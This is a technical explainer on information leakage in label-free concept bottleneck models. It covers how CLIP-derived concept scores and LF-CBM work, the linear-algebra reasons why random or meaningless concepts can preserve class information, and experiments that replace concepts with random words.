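# Information leakage through soft concept activations in label-free concept bottleneck models

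## How label-free concept bottleneck models work and what leakage means in them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "a red head" or "four wheels", and then predicts the image's class from those scores alone. CBMs are meant to be interpretable, which means that people can inspect how they work. Early CBMs needed people to label which concepts were present in each image. A label-free CBM instead gets its concept scores from a vision-language model, usually CLIP, which rates how well a piece of text matches an image.

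Several research groups have replaced the concepts in label-free CBMs with random dictionary words, random strings of letters or untrained layers of random numbers, and in many of these experiments accuracy hardly fell. The scores must therefore carry information about the classes that is unrelated to the concepts' names, which researchers call information leakage. Leakage matters because CBMs are built to explain their predictions. A user who reads that the model chose "woodpecker" because of "a red head" needs that score to measure whether the bird has a red head.

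### One image and three concepts

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They wrote it as f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into concept scores and f turns the scores into a prediction. In one of their applications, the concepts are findings such as bone spurs, and the prediction is the severity of arthritis.

Suppose g scores a photograph of a bird on three concepts, giving 0.9 for "a red head", 0.7 for "black wings" and 0.1 for "webbed feet". The second stage is usually a linear layer, which holds one weight for each pair of class and concept. With weights of 2, 1 and −1, the class "woodpecker" gets 1.8 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 2.4. With weights of −1, 0 and 3, "duck" gets −0.9 + 0 + 0.3 = −0.6. The model predicts "woodpecker", and a user can see that the red head contributed 1.8 of the 2.4. If the user notices that the head is actually brown, they can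 set 0.9 to 0, which shrinks the lead of "woodpecker" over "duck" from 3.0 to 0.3. Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention.

The scores in this example are soft activations, which are real numbers, whereas hard activations can only be 0 or 1. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on CBMs in *What's in the Bottle?* and found that soft activations are much more common than hard ones.

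Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages. In independent training, f learns from the human concept labels and receives g's output only when the model is in use. In sequential training, g is trained first, and f then learns from g's predicted scores. Joint training fits both stages at once and balances errors on the concepts against errors on the class.

### CLIP's shared space for images and texts

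CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. As *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes, training on a batch of image-text pairs raises the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and the embedding of its own text, and lowers the similarity between that image's embedding and those of the other texts in the batch. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

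After this training, CLIP can classify photographs into classes that weren't chosen in advance, by embedding the candidate class names and picking the one most similar to the photograph. Concept scores are computed the same way. Here, "CLIP similarity" means the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of an image and its embedding of a text. Any text gets a score on every image, whether it is "a red head", "teapot" or a row of random letters, and no output is reserved for "does not apply".

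### LF-CBM, step by step

*Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) introduces LF-CBM, a method that converts an existing vision network into a CBM without concept labels. The existing network, called the backbone, stays frozen and turns each image into a vector of d features.

The concept list comes from GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, for the things most commonly seen around it, and for its superclasses. They ran every prompt twice and pooled the answers. Five filters then shorten the list. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck, they published one full run, which started from 177 concepts:

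| Filter deletes concepts that are | Cut-off | Examples from CIFAR-10 | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| too long | over 30 characters | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" | 174 |
| too close to a class name | text similarity above 0.85 | "a car", "a plane", "truck driver" | 164 |
| too close to another concept | text similarity above 0.9 | "the ocean" (beside "the sea") | 154 |
| absent from the training images | mean of the five highest CLIP similarities below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" | 147 |
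| poorly matched after training | validation similarity below 0.45 | "a bed", "a wheel", "a crew" | 142 |

The class-name filter prevents explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat". The cut-off for absent concepts ranges from 0.25 for CIFAR-10 to 0.28 for ImageNet. The filter for poorly matched concepts can only run once the concept layer exists.

To build that layer, Oikarinen and colleagues compute a matrix P. Its entry P_ij is the CLIP similarity between training image i and concept j, so each column of P records how one concept scores across the whole training set. They then train the projection layer W_c, a matrix that starts from random values and maps the d backbone features to k concept activations. Write q_j for the activations of concept j across all training images, and p_j for the matching column of P. Training adjusts W_c to make the two columns alike, by a measure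 that they call cos cubed:

sim(q_j, p_j) = (q̄_j³ · p̄_j³) / (‖q̄_j³‖ ‖p̄_j³‖)

The bar means the column has been rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to each entry separately. The result is the cosine similarity between the two cubed columns, so it lies between −1 and 1.

The third power makes the measure more sensitive to images that activate the concept strongly. Suppose one image lies 3 standard deviations above the mean in both columns and another lies 0.5 above it in both. The first image adds 36 times as much to the numerator as the second without the cube, and 46,656 times as much with it. Oikarinen and Weng had found that plain cosine similarity does badly at matching neurons to concepts, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures on output neurons whose correct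 names they knew, they named 63% of neurons correctly on average with cos cubed and 10% with plain cosine. The drawback of the cube is that training constrains activations mainly at their extremes. On the many images near the mean, the activations that W_c produces can differ from CLIP's with little effect on the measure.

The method then removes concepts whose similarity on held-out validation images is below 0.45. Oikarinen and colleagues chose this cutoff by hand, judging that similarity above it was a good sign that a neuron was interpretable.

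The final layer W_F maps the k activations to scores for the C classes. Oikarinen and colleagues fit it by minimising the classification error plus an elastic-net penalty, λ[(1 − α)½‖W_F‖_F + α‖W_F‖₁,₁]. ‖W_F‖₁,₁, the sum of the absolute weights, drives most weights to exactly zero, while ‖W_F‖_F, the Frobenius norm, penalises large weights. With α at 0.99, the sum of absolute weights dominates, and λ controls how many weights stay non-zero. Oikarinen and colleagues chose λ so that each class kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights, a count that later work averages over classes and calls the number of effective concepts (NEC).

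The model rescales each concept's activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, then multiplies it by the concept's weight for a class to get its contribution to that class. An activation below the mean becomes negative, so it also counts as evidence. In one bird example, "a red head" contributed most to the prediction "red-headed woodpecker", and the lack of "a rosy breast" also increased the model's confidence.

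The published models have the following sizes and accuracies. CUB is a dataset of bird species, Places365 is a dataset of scenes, and ImageNet is a general collection with 1,000 classes. The "standard" columns give accuracy without a concept layer.

| Dataset | Concepts | LF-CBM | LF-CBM, no sparsity | Standard, sparse | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 86.40% | 87.50% | 82.96% | 88.80% |
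| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 65.13% | 67.93% | 58.34% | 70.10% |
| CUB | 211 | 74.31% | 74.25% | 75.96% | 76.70% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 43.68% | 48.25% | 38.46% | 48.56% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 71.95% | 74.09% | 74.35% | 76.13% |

(The CIFAR-10 run with 142 concepts used a freshly generated list.)

On three of the five datasets, LF-CBM beats a standard network with an equally sparse final layer. A likely reason is that every concept activation is a weighted sum of all d backbone features, so thirty concept weights can draw on the whole feature vector. Thirty weights in the standard network's final layer can use only thirty features.

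Accuracy also depends little on the filters. On CIFAR-10 it was 86.26% with all five filters and 86.56% with none, and a regenerated ImageNet concept list gave 71.89%. Oikarinen and colleagues interpreted this as robustness to small changes in the concept set. Accuracy would be just as stable if the words hardly mattered, and this comparison cannot distinguish the two explanations because every list came from sensible prompts.

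### Models that use CLIP similarities directly

LF-CBM is a trained-projection model. It takes features from any backbone and trains W_c to map them to activations that approximate a target supplied by CLIP. Direct-similarity models skip that training and use the CLIP similarities as activations, so they need CLIP's image encoder as their backbone.

Post-hoc CBM is an early direct-similarity model. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) computes a concept's activation as ⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖², where f(x) is the backbone's embedding of the image and c is the text embedding of the concept. This is the CLIP similarity, apart from the scaling of the two vectors. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge that links "cat" to "whiskers", for example. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class from the activations. The model reached 83.3%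 accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 206 concepts and 60.0% on CIFAR-100 with 527. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the backbone features, reached 88.8% and 70.1%. The method also has a version that learns its concept vectors from labelled example images, and a hybrid that closes most of the gap to the linear probe by adding a second path from the embedding to the classes that bypasses the bottleneck.

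*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduces LaBo, which uses a smaller language model to cut 500 GPT-3 sentences per class into short phrases. It then selects phrases that each fit few classes and together cover many different appearances. The concept scores are dot products of CLIP embeddings, and LaBo trains only the final layer. Over eleven datasets with full training data, LaBo averaged 85.72% accuracy, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.35% and the linear probe 51.69%. LM4CV, a 2023 method by Yan and colleagues, also uses a language model to propose attributes, CLIP to score them, and a linear layer to classify.

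The difference between the families affects what an experiment with nonsense words can show. In a direct-similarity model, the text alone determines how backbone features are turned into an activation, whereas LF-CBM learns this mapping in training, and the learned row of W_c may match its word well or badly. In both families, the final layer receives weighted sums of backbone features. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) repeats a point from earlier work that even random sums can be enough for classification if there are enough of them.

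### What counts as leakage

Information leakage occurs when concept activations carry information about the class beyond whether the named concepts are present. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) expresses this using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true label of a concept, Ĉ the model's activation for it, and Y the class. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). Inter-concept leakage occurs when a concept's activation carries more information about another concept than its true label does.

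The definition does not imply that leakage is good or bad. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model may need some leakage to be accurate. He does not claim that leakage is always harmless.

Even a small difference in a concept's activations between classes can cause leakage. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs, and one of its concepts is "teapot". No image contains a teapot, but the CLIP similarity for the word happens to be slightly higher on cats.

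| Image | CLIP similarity to "teapot" | Hard activation, threshold 0.25 | 1,000 × (similarity − 0.179) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0.183 | 0 | +4 |
| Cat 2 | 0.181 | 0 | +2 |
| Dog 1 | 0.177 | 0 | −2 |
| Dog 2 | 0.175 | 0 | −4 |

The true label "teapot present" is 0 for all four images, so it gives no information about the class. The soft activation separates cats from dogs perfectly, and a linear layer needs only a large weight and an offset to use it. If the model rescales its activations to standard deviation 1, as LF-CBM does, the weight doesn't need to be large. The hard activation is 0 for all four images, so it can't separate the classes.

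Real scores would overlap between classes. If the class averages still differed by 0.006 but the scores of single images were normally distributed around them with a standard deviation of 0.02, one irrelevant word would classify only 56% of images correctly. A hundred such words that varied independently would together classify about 93% correctly, and four hundred about 99.9%. Real CLIP scores don't vary independently from word to word, so the gain would be smaller, but adding words would still improve accuracy.

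Two groups described leakage in 2021, before label-free models existed, in CBMs with human concept labels. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, graded arthritis from knee X-rays with only one concept at a time. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, lower than the 0.59 to 0.80 of a model given the true value of the same concept. Errors under sequential and independent training were much closer to those of the true-concept model, which suggested that joint training was the cause. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage under sequential training as well. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even from soft scores for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data with every 4 and 5 removed. It was 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.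 They explain that a soft score reflects how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, so it preserves part of the layout of the data even when no image is on the positive side.

Hard activations remove much of this leakage, but not always. In the synthetic data of *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), where the concepts were uninformative by design, soft scores gave high accuracy, while accuracy with hard ones fell to about 0.5. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that hard CBMs cannot leak by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, drew 100 random boundaries through images of digits and used the side on which each image fell as a hard concept. These meaningless concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, against 92% for the soft versions. This result is compatible with the 2025 definition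 because the true concept labels already carry the information, and the hard activations add nothing beyond them. For a label-free model, the location of the threshold matters more. The teapot score is harmless with a threshold of 0.25, but at 0.179 the hard activation is 1 for both cats and 0 for both dogs, so it leaks as much as the soft one.

### What changes without concept labels

The formal definition of leakage compares an activation with the true label C. In a dataset with human labels, a high score for "a red head" on a bird labeled brown-headed is a countable error. A label-free CBM has no C. LF-CBM's target is the matrix P of CLIP scores, so its training and its 0.45 cut-off are both based on agreement with CLIP. If CLIP's score for "teapot" is higher on images of cats, a projection layer that reproduces this pattern counts as correct under LF-CBM's criteria.

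CLIP similarity has no fixed level at which a concept counts as present. Oikarinen and colleagues had to lower their cut-off for removing absent concepts on CIFAR, because CLIP gives low scores to its small, coarse images. Even with the lower cut-off, the filter removed "legs" from the concept list for a dataset with many images of horses, deer and dogs.

Human judgement can partly replace labels. Oikarinen and colleagues paid online workers to look at the ten validation images that most activated each of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts and rate how well the concept's name fitted. The average rating was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for neurons of the unmodified backbone with automatically generated names. These ratings are fair evidence about each concept's highest-scoring images, but the teapot differences are among lower-scoring images, which no rater saw.

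Label-free CBMs also cannot use independent training, because it fits the final layer to true concept labels. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training may be the only way to get a CBM that behaves as intended. A label-free CBM has to fit its final layer to the soft scores instead, which is the sequential arrangement in which Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage.

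## The mathematical argument: why enough concepts of any kind preserve class information

Concept scores are weighted sums of the backbone's features. A final layer that receives enough scores can reverse the weighting and classify images exactly as a linear probe on the features would, whatever the concepts are named. With fewer concepts than features, the match is approximate, and how close it is depends on the concepts, the classes and the training.

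### Two linear layers are one linear layer

Let z be the vector of d features that the backbone computes from an image. The projection layer turns z into k activations, W_c z. The final layer turns those into class scores by multiplying them by W_F and adding a constant b for each class:

W_F(W_c z) + b = (W_F W_c)z + b

The product W_F W_c is a single matrix with one row per class and one column per feature, the same form as a linear probe. LF-CBM's rescaling of the activations doesn't change this, because the final layer's weights and constants can absorb it. In a direct-similarity model, row j of W_c is the text embedding of concept j.

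Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this collapse the linearity problem. They argue that it makes LF-CBM's behaviour independent of the concept set. To prevent it, they put a non-linear function inside the concept layer, so the matrices no longer multiply into a single matrix.

Their conclusion about the concept set needs a further condition. Each class's row of W_F W_c is a weighted sum of the rows of W_c, so a model with three concepts can only build classifiers from three directions in feature space. The model can represent every linear classifier only if W_c has rank d, meaning its rows span all d dimensions, and this requires at least d concepts.

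When W_c has rank d, the final layer can reproduce any probe. The pseudo-inverse W_c⁺ = (W_cᵀW_c)⁻¹W_cᵀ recovers the features z from the activations W_c z, because W_c⁺W_c z = z. If V is the probe's weight matrix, the final layer W_F = V W_c⁺ gives W_F W_c = V, so the CBM produces the probe's scores on every image, including images outside the training set.

This calculation does not depend on what the concepts mean. If the final layer has no penalty on its weights, its lowest possible training error equals the linear probe's for every concept list that gives W_c rank d. High accuracy from such a model is therefore no evidence either way about whether the concepts are relevant, since relevant and irrelevant lists would reach the same accuracy.

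### A worked example with two features

Take a backbone with d = 2 features and a probe that scores one class with the weights (2, −1). An image with features (0.96, 0.28) gets 1.92 − 0.28 = 1.64. Two different pairs of concepts can rebuild this probe:

| Text vectors | Cosine similarity between them | Image's concept scores | Final-layer weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 2.2 | 2.6 |
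| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.8 and 0.936 | −7.14 and 7.86 | 15.0 |

With the first pair, 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2.2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, −1), so the image's score is 0.4 × 0.8 + 2.2 × 0.6 = 1.64, as before. The second pair also gives 1.64, but by subtracting one large number from another. Its vectors point in almost the same direction, so the information the probe uses lies in the small difference between the two concept scores, and the final layer has to magnify that difference.

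Large weights magnify errors. If the second concept's score is off by 0.01, the class score changes by 0.022 with the first pair and by 0.079 with the second. Large weights also increase the penalty that LF-CBM and similar models put on the final layer. If the penalty is strong enough, training will produce a worse copy of the probe instead of reaching the sum of 15.0 that an exact copy requires. Linear independence is therefore enough for an exact match in principle, but a penalised model can fall short of it when its texts are similar.

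For two text vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the weight vector can be up to 1/√(1 − c) times as long as the probe. This factor is 5 at a similarity of 0.96 and about 3.2 at 0.9. Like LF-CBM, *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) filters out near-duplicate concepts, using a cut-off of 0.9 in CLIP text similarity, which also limits the factor for any two concepts taken alone. The filter does not guarantee a limit for a long list, because many moderately similar texts can together be close to linearly dependent.

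When there are more concepts than features, many different final layers give identical predictions. If a third concept with the text vector (1, 0) is added to the first pair, the weights 0.4, 2.2 and 0 still rebuild the probe, but so do −0.2, 1.4 and 1. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, 2.33, is 0, 1.67 and 0.67, which drops the first concept. A sparsity penalty favours that solution because of the angles between the vectors, even if the first concept is the only one visible in the image. LF-CBM's ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts for 2,048 features, so for each class there are at least 2,457 independent ways to change the weights without changing any score.

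### Theorem 4.1: an untrained layer with fewer concepts than features

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out what happens when k is smaller than d. They studied an untrained random projection layer, in which every entry of W_c is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their Theorem 4.1 takes any class score that a linear probe can compute, f(z) = wᵀz + b, and asks how closely a final layer can copy it from the random activations. The error E(k) is the mean squared difference between the original and the best copy, averaged over images and over random draws of W_c. They prove that

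E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k < d, and E(k) = 0 when k ≥ d.

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the probe's squared weights, and λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix Σ, is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most. The theorem requires Σ to be positive definite, meaning the features vary in every direction. It also requires a final layer that can use every concept, with weights of any size.

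The proof has four steps:

1. The copy has its own constant, which can cancel any average difference between the two scores. The remaining error is the variance of (w − W_cᵀw̃)ᵀz, where w̃ holds the final layer's weights.
2. No direction in feature space has a variance above λ_max, so the error is at most λ_max ‖w − W_cᵀw̃‖².
3. By varying w̃, the final layer can turn W_cᵀw̃ into any weighted sum of the rows of W_c. The smallest possible value of ‖w − W_cᵀw̃‖² is therefore the squared distance from w to the subspace that the k rows span.
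4. Rows drawn from this distribution favour no direction, so they span a random k-dimensional subspace. On average, each of d perpendicular directions holds 1/d of ‖w‖². The subspace covers k of them and misses the other d − k, which leaves (1 − k/d)‖w‖².

The two-feature example illustrates the last step. The probe (2, −1) has ‖w‖² = 5. Used alone, the concept (0.6, 0.8) misses 2.2² = 4.84 of this, and (0.8, −0.6) misses 0.4² = 0.16. The average is 2.5, which is half of 5, as the formula gives for k = 1 and d = 2. A single random concept can miss much more or much less than the average.

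A model with C classes has a separate set of final-layer weights for each class, so Srivastava and colleagues apply the bound to each class score and add up the results. When k is at least d, a random layer can reproduce any linear classifier exactly, with probability 1, because random normal rows are almost never linearly dependent. Srivastava and colleagues' conference slides describe this case as approximation, but the layer only approximates the classifier when k is less than d.

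Most of their experiments fall in the exact range. Their random layers had 1,024 concepts for the two CIFAR datasets, 512 for CUB, 2,048 for Places365 and 4,096 for ImageNet. These numbers match or exceed the number of backbone features in every case except CUB with a CLIP backbone, which had 512 concepts and 1,024 features.

### The bound at LF-CBM's sizes

The factor 1 − k/d is easy to compute for the published LF-CBM models. The last column of this table gives the difference in accuracy between a standard network and LF-CBM without its sparsity constraint, calculated from Oikarinen and colleagues' reported results.

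| Dataset | Backbone | Concepts (k) | Features (d) | 1 − k/d | Accuracy gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 128 | 1,024 | 0.875 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 824 | 1,024 | 0.195 | 2.17 |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 211 | 512 | 0.588 | 2.45 |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | 2,202 | 2,048 | 0 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4,505 | 2,048 | 0 | 2.04 |

For Places365 and ImageNet, a layer of this size could carry everything a linear probe uses, even if every concept were meaningless. The other three models have layers too small for this. CIFAR-10 falls furthest short, with a bound still at 87.5% of its starting value.

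The accuracy gap doesn't grow with the factor. The CIFAR-10 model has a factor of 0.875 and loses 1.30 points, while the ImageNet model has a factor of 0 and loses 2.04. Some of the mismatch comes from the comparison itself, because Oikarinen and colleagues took the standard CIFAR accuracies from earlier work, which may have used a different set-up.

Another likely cause of the ImageNet gap is that training doesn't reach the final layer that the theorem proves exists. With thousands of concepts, many of them related, the exact solution may need weights so large that the optimiser stops before reaching them. Wang and Paschke's results fit this explanation. They used random dictionary phrases as concepts for a CLIP backbone with 512 features and trained the final layer without a sparsity penalty. With 512 phrases, the model reached 92.63% on CIFAR-10, about two points below the linear probe's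 94.59%.

### Why far fewer than d concepts can be enough

The small gap on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain from the bound, as is the 89.78% accuracy that Wang and Paschke's model reached with only 64 random phrases. With 64 concepts and 512 features, 1 − k/d is again 0.875, so the theorem allows a large squared error. This is compatible with high accuracy because squared error predicts accuracy poorly.

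A classifier's prediction depends only on which class score is highest. Suppose the probe gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 1, and the copy gives them 3 and 2. The squared errors are 4 and 1, yet both models predict "cat". Halving every score on every image would produce a large squared error without changing any predictions.

Consider two classes that form round clouds in a space of 512 features, where each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A random set of k concepts keeps, on average, k/512 of the squared distance between the two centres, while the clouds' spread in the remaining directions stays at 1. With 64 concepts, centres that were 10 apart are still about 3.5 apart. The accuracy of the best linear classifier then depends heavily on how far apart the classes were to begin with:

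| Distance between class centres | 8 concepts | 64 concepts | 512 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 standard deviations | 73% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 2 standard deviations | 55% | 64% | 84% |

When the classes are far apart, the model can lose most of the distance between them and still distinguish them. Wang and Paschke found a similar pattern on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 63.46% with 8 random phrases and 89.78% with 64. When the classes start close together, reducing the number of concepts from 512 to 64 lowers accuracy by 20 points.

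Having few classes helps for a related reason. Adding the same amount to every class score changes no prediction, so only the differences between the classes' weight vectors matter. For C classes, these differences span at most C − 1 dimensions. A ten-class probe therefore uses at most nine directions in feature space, whether the backbone has 512 features or 2,048. Nine concepts whose vectors spanned those directions would reproduce its predictions. Random concepts capture only part of each direction, but with ten classes they need to separate only 45 pairs of classes. With 200 classes there are 19,900 pairs, and the most similar pairs are likely to be much closer together.

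Shi, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Is margin preserved after random projection?*, give a formal version of the argument about distance. They measure how well a linear classifier separates two classes by its normalised margin γ. This is the smallest cosine similarity between the classifier's weight vector and any image's feature vector, after reversing the sign of the vectors in one class. For m images, they prove that a random normal projection to k dimensions, with

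k > 12/(3ε² − 2ε³) × ln(6m/δ),

keeps the classes separable with a margin of at least γ − 2ε/(1 − ε). This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and ε, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much distortion is acceptable. For C classes the logarithm becomes ln(6Cm/δ), and the formula for the remaining margin changes.

The formula doesn't include the number of features d, so a larger backbone that separates the classes with the same margin needs no more random concepts than a smaller one. The formula depends on the number of classes only through a logarithm, so adding classes probably matters mainly because similar classes tend to shrink the margin.

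The guarantee is too conservative to predict how many concepts a real model needs. For 50,000 images, a generous margin of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it requires about 1,990 concepts, nearly four times the 512 features in Wang and Paschke's backbone. One reason is that it must hold for every image. Shi and colleagues also quote a 2006 result by Balcan and colleagues that allows a fraction ρ of images to miss the required margin. It requires k ≥ (c/γ²) ln(1/(ρδ)) for some constant c, and the remaining images keep half the original margin. This is closer to how researchers judge a CBM, since a model with 90% accuracy still misclassifies one image in ten. Under this formula, halving the margin quadruples the number of concepts required.

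Wang and Paschke state that if a linear classifier can separate the classes, a number of random concepts proportional to d is enough to keep them separable with high probability, and that a tree of m smaller bottlenecks needs about m times as many. Their 64-phrase model classifies most images correctly with far fewer concepts than that.

### Features that vary unevenly

The bound in Theorem 4.1 uses λ_max for every direction, although real features may vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose the first of two features has a variance of 1 and the second only 0.01. The scores from the probe (2, −1) then have a variance of 4.01. For a single random concept, the bound on the squared error is 2.5, but the actual average is only 0.37, or about 9% of the scores' variance. The error is this small because nearly every concept responds to the first feature, which accounts for almost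 all of the variance in the scores.

Uneven variation can also make random concepts worse. A probe that uses only the second feature loses 91% of its variance when the model has a single random concept, because the first feature's larger variation masks the second. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case with four points at the corners of a square, the top two in one class and the bottom two in the other. A random projection onto a line keeps the classes separate half of the time. Stretching the square to ten times its width leaves the vertical gap between the classes unchanged but lowers that chance to about 6%.

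Random concepts therefore preserve class differences best when those differences are among the largest between images, as is plausibly true of cats and trucks. Two species of sparrow may differ in features that vary less than the background or the bird's pose, in which case a random list would need more concepts to preserve the difference.

### Text embeddings, trained projections and sparse final layers

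Real label-free CBMs depart from the theorem's assumptions. In a direct-similarity model, the rows of W_c are CLIP text embeddings, not random normal draws. With at least d concepts, this doesn't affect the exact result, which depends only on rank. With fewer than d, the fourth step of the proof no longer holds, because it requires rows that favour no direction and CLIP's text encoder places texts with related meanings close together. Text embeddings that point along the differences between classes can capture more than k/d of what the probe uses, while embeddings of nearly identical texts capture less.

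LF-CBM trains the output of each row of W_c to approximate one concept's CLIP scores. Two concepts with similar scores across the training images will tend to get similar rows, which makes W_c harder to invert. But CLIP's scores may reflect differences between the classes, so trained rows may point in more useful directions than random ones. Theorem 4.1 covers neither effect, so the values of 1 − k/d for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB describe a random layer of the same size rather than the trained model.

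The sparse final layer is the largest departure from the theorem's assumptions. Each class score in the published LF-CBM models is a sum of only about 30 activations, however many concepts the model has. With 30 random concepts fixed in advance and 2,048 features, the factor 1 − k/d is 0.985 instead of 0. LF-CBM does better than a fixed draw because it can choose a different 30 for every class from thousands of candidates, which the theorem doesn't account for. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that CBMs should be compared at a fixed number of concepts per class, and proposed NEC for this purpose. They reasoned that a random layer loses its advantage when each class can use only a few concepts.

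## Experiments that swap in random words where concept scores come straight from CLIP

Direct-similarity models are the simplest place to test whether a concept's words matter. A researcher can replace the concept list with random words and retrain the final layer, keeping CLIP, the images and the training procedure the same. If the new model is as accurate as the original, the original's accuracy is no evidence that it used the meaning of its concepts.

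### Three kinds of text for 200 bird species

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, ran this test on CUB. They used ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP with 512 features, and trained a linear classifier on the CLIP similarities between each image and a list of texts. They filled the list in three ways:

- attributes from GPT-3, which they asked for visual features that distinguish each species in a photo
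- random words, in groups of one to five from the whole English vocabulary
- one to three random colours followed by "wings", such as "red wings"

With 512 texts, random words were as accurate as GPT-3 attributes. Cutting the random list to 256 reduced accuracy only slightly, but cutting it to 64 reduced accuracy sharply. According to the paper's abstract, the finding covers eight datasets, but the comparison in the main text uses only CUB.

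The colour phrases did worse than random words when the list was long, even though wing colour is relevant to birds and most English words are not. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the phrases' similar embeddings, which lose information about the image. When the list was short, the colour phrases did better than random words. Relevance to birds therefore seems to help when the list is short, while variety among the texts matters more when it is long.

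Selection may partly explain why GPT-3 attributes outperform random words with 64 texts. Yan and colleagues describe comparing random words with their own method, which searches a large pool for attributes that separate the classes. This search raises accuracy considerably when the list is short. With 32 GPT-3 attributes, accuracy on CUB was 60.27% after the search and 40.58% with attributes sampled uniformly from the pool.

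The search also worked with attributes that GPT-3 had written for ImageNet's classes rather than for the species in the dataset, and 32 of them gave 60.41%. This is a milder change than swapping in random words, since ImageNet includes many birds.

### Whether the texts need to be nearly orthogonal

Yan and colleagues conjecture that random words work because their CLIP embeddings are nearly orthogonal (almost at right angles to one another). Projecting an image's d features onto d orthogonal vectors does preserve all their information, but orthogonality isn't necessary. As the previous section showed, the final layer can recover the features from projections onto any d linearly independent vectors. Orthogonality only keeps the required weights small.

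CLIP's scores also suggest that the embeddings are far from orthogonal. If 512 text embeddings were exactly orthogonal, the squares of an image's 512 similarities would add up to 1, so the root mean square similarity would be 1/√512, or about 0.044. CLIP similarities are usually several times higher than that, even for texts unrelated to the image. At most 25 orthogonal texts could each have a similarity of 0.2 to the same image, because 25 × 0.2² = 1. Hundreds of texts can have such scores only if their embeddings share a component.

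That common component need not do much harm. If every pair of the 512 texts had a cosine similarity of 0.7, the smallest eigenvalue of their similarity matrix would be 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the final layer could rebuild any linear probe with weight vectors at most 1/√0.3 ≈ 1.8 times as long as the probe's.

The 256 random words still did well even though 256 vectors can't span 512 dimensions, so neither orthogonality nor linear independence explains the result. One explanation is that a classifier can lose much of the distance between classes and still tell them apart. Another, from Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, is that the images' features may not use all d dimensions.

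Suppose the features lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then z = Ua, where the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the subspace and a holds the image's m coordinates. The concept activations are W_c U a. If W_c holds at least m random normal rows, W_c U almost certainly has rank m, and its pseudo-inverse recovers a. For a linear probe with weights V, the final layer

W_F = V U (W_c U)⁺

gives exactly the probe's scores. Theorem 4.1 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the features vary in every direction.

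For example, if the features of bird photographs varied in only 200 of CLIP's 512 dimensions, 256 random projections would preserve all of the features, but 64 would not. Real features probably lie only near such a subspace, if at all, so they could be recovered only approximately. Schmalwasser and colleagues also consider features that lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface. Random projections can also preserve the distances between images on that surface, but recovering the features may require a non-linear classifier.

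### Random phrases and sensible concepts with equal budgets

Wang and Paschke repeated the replacement with the same CLIP backbone on more datasets. They made each random phrase by joining one to five words from a list of about 500,000 English words. On CIFAR-10, a flat model (one with all its concepts in a single layer) reached 84.01% with 32 phrases and about 90% with 64.

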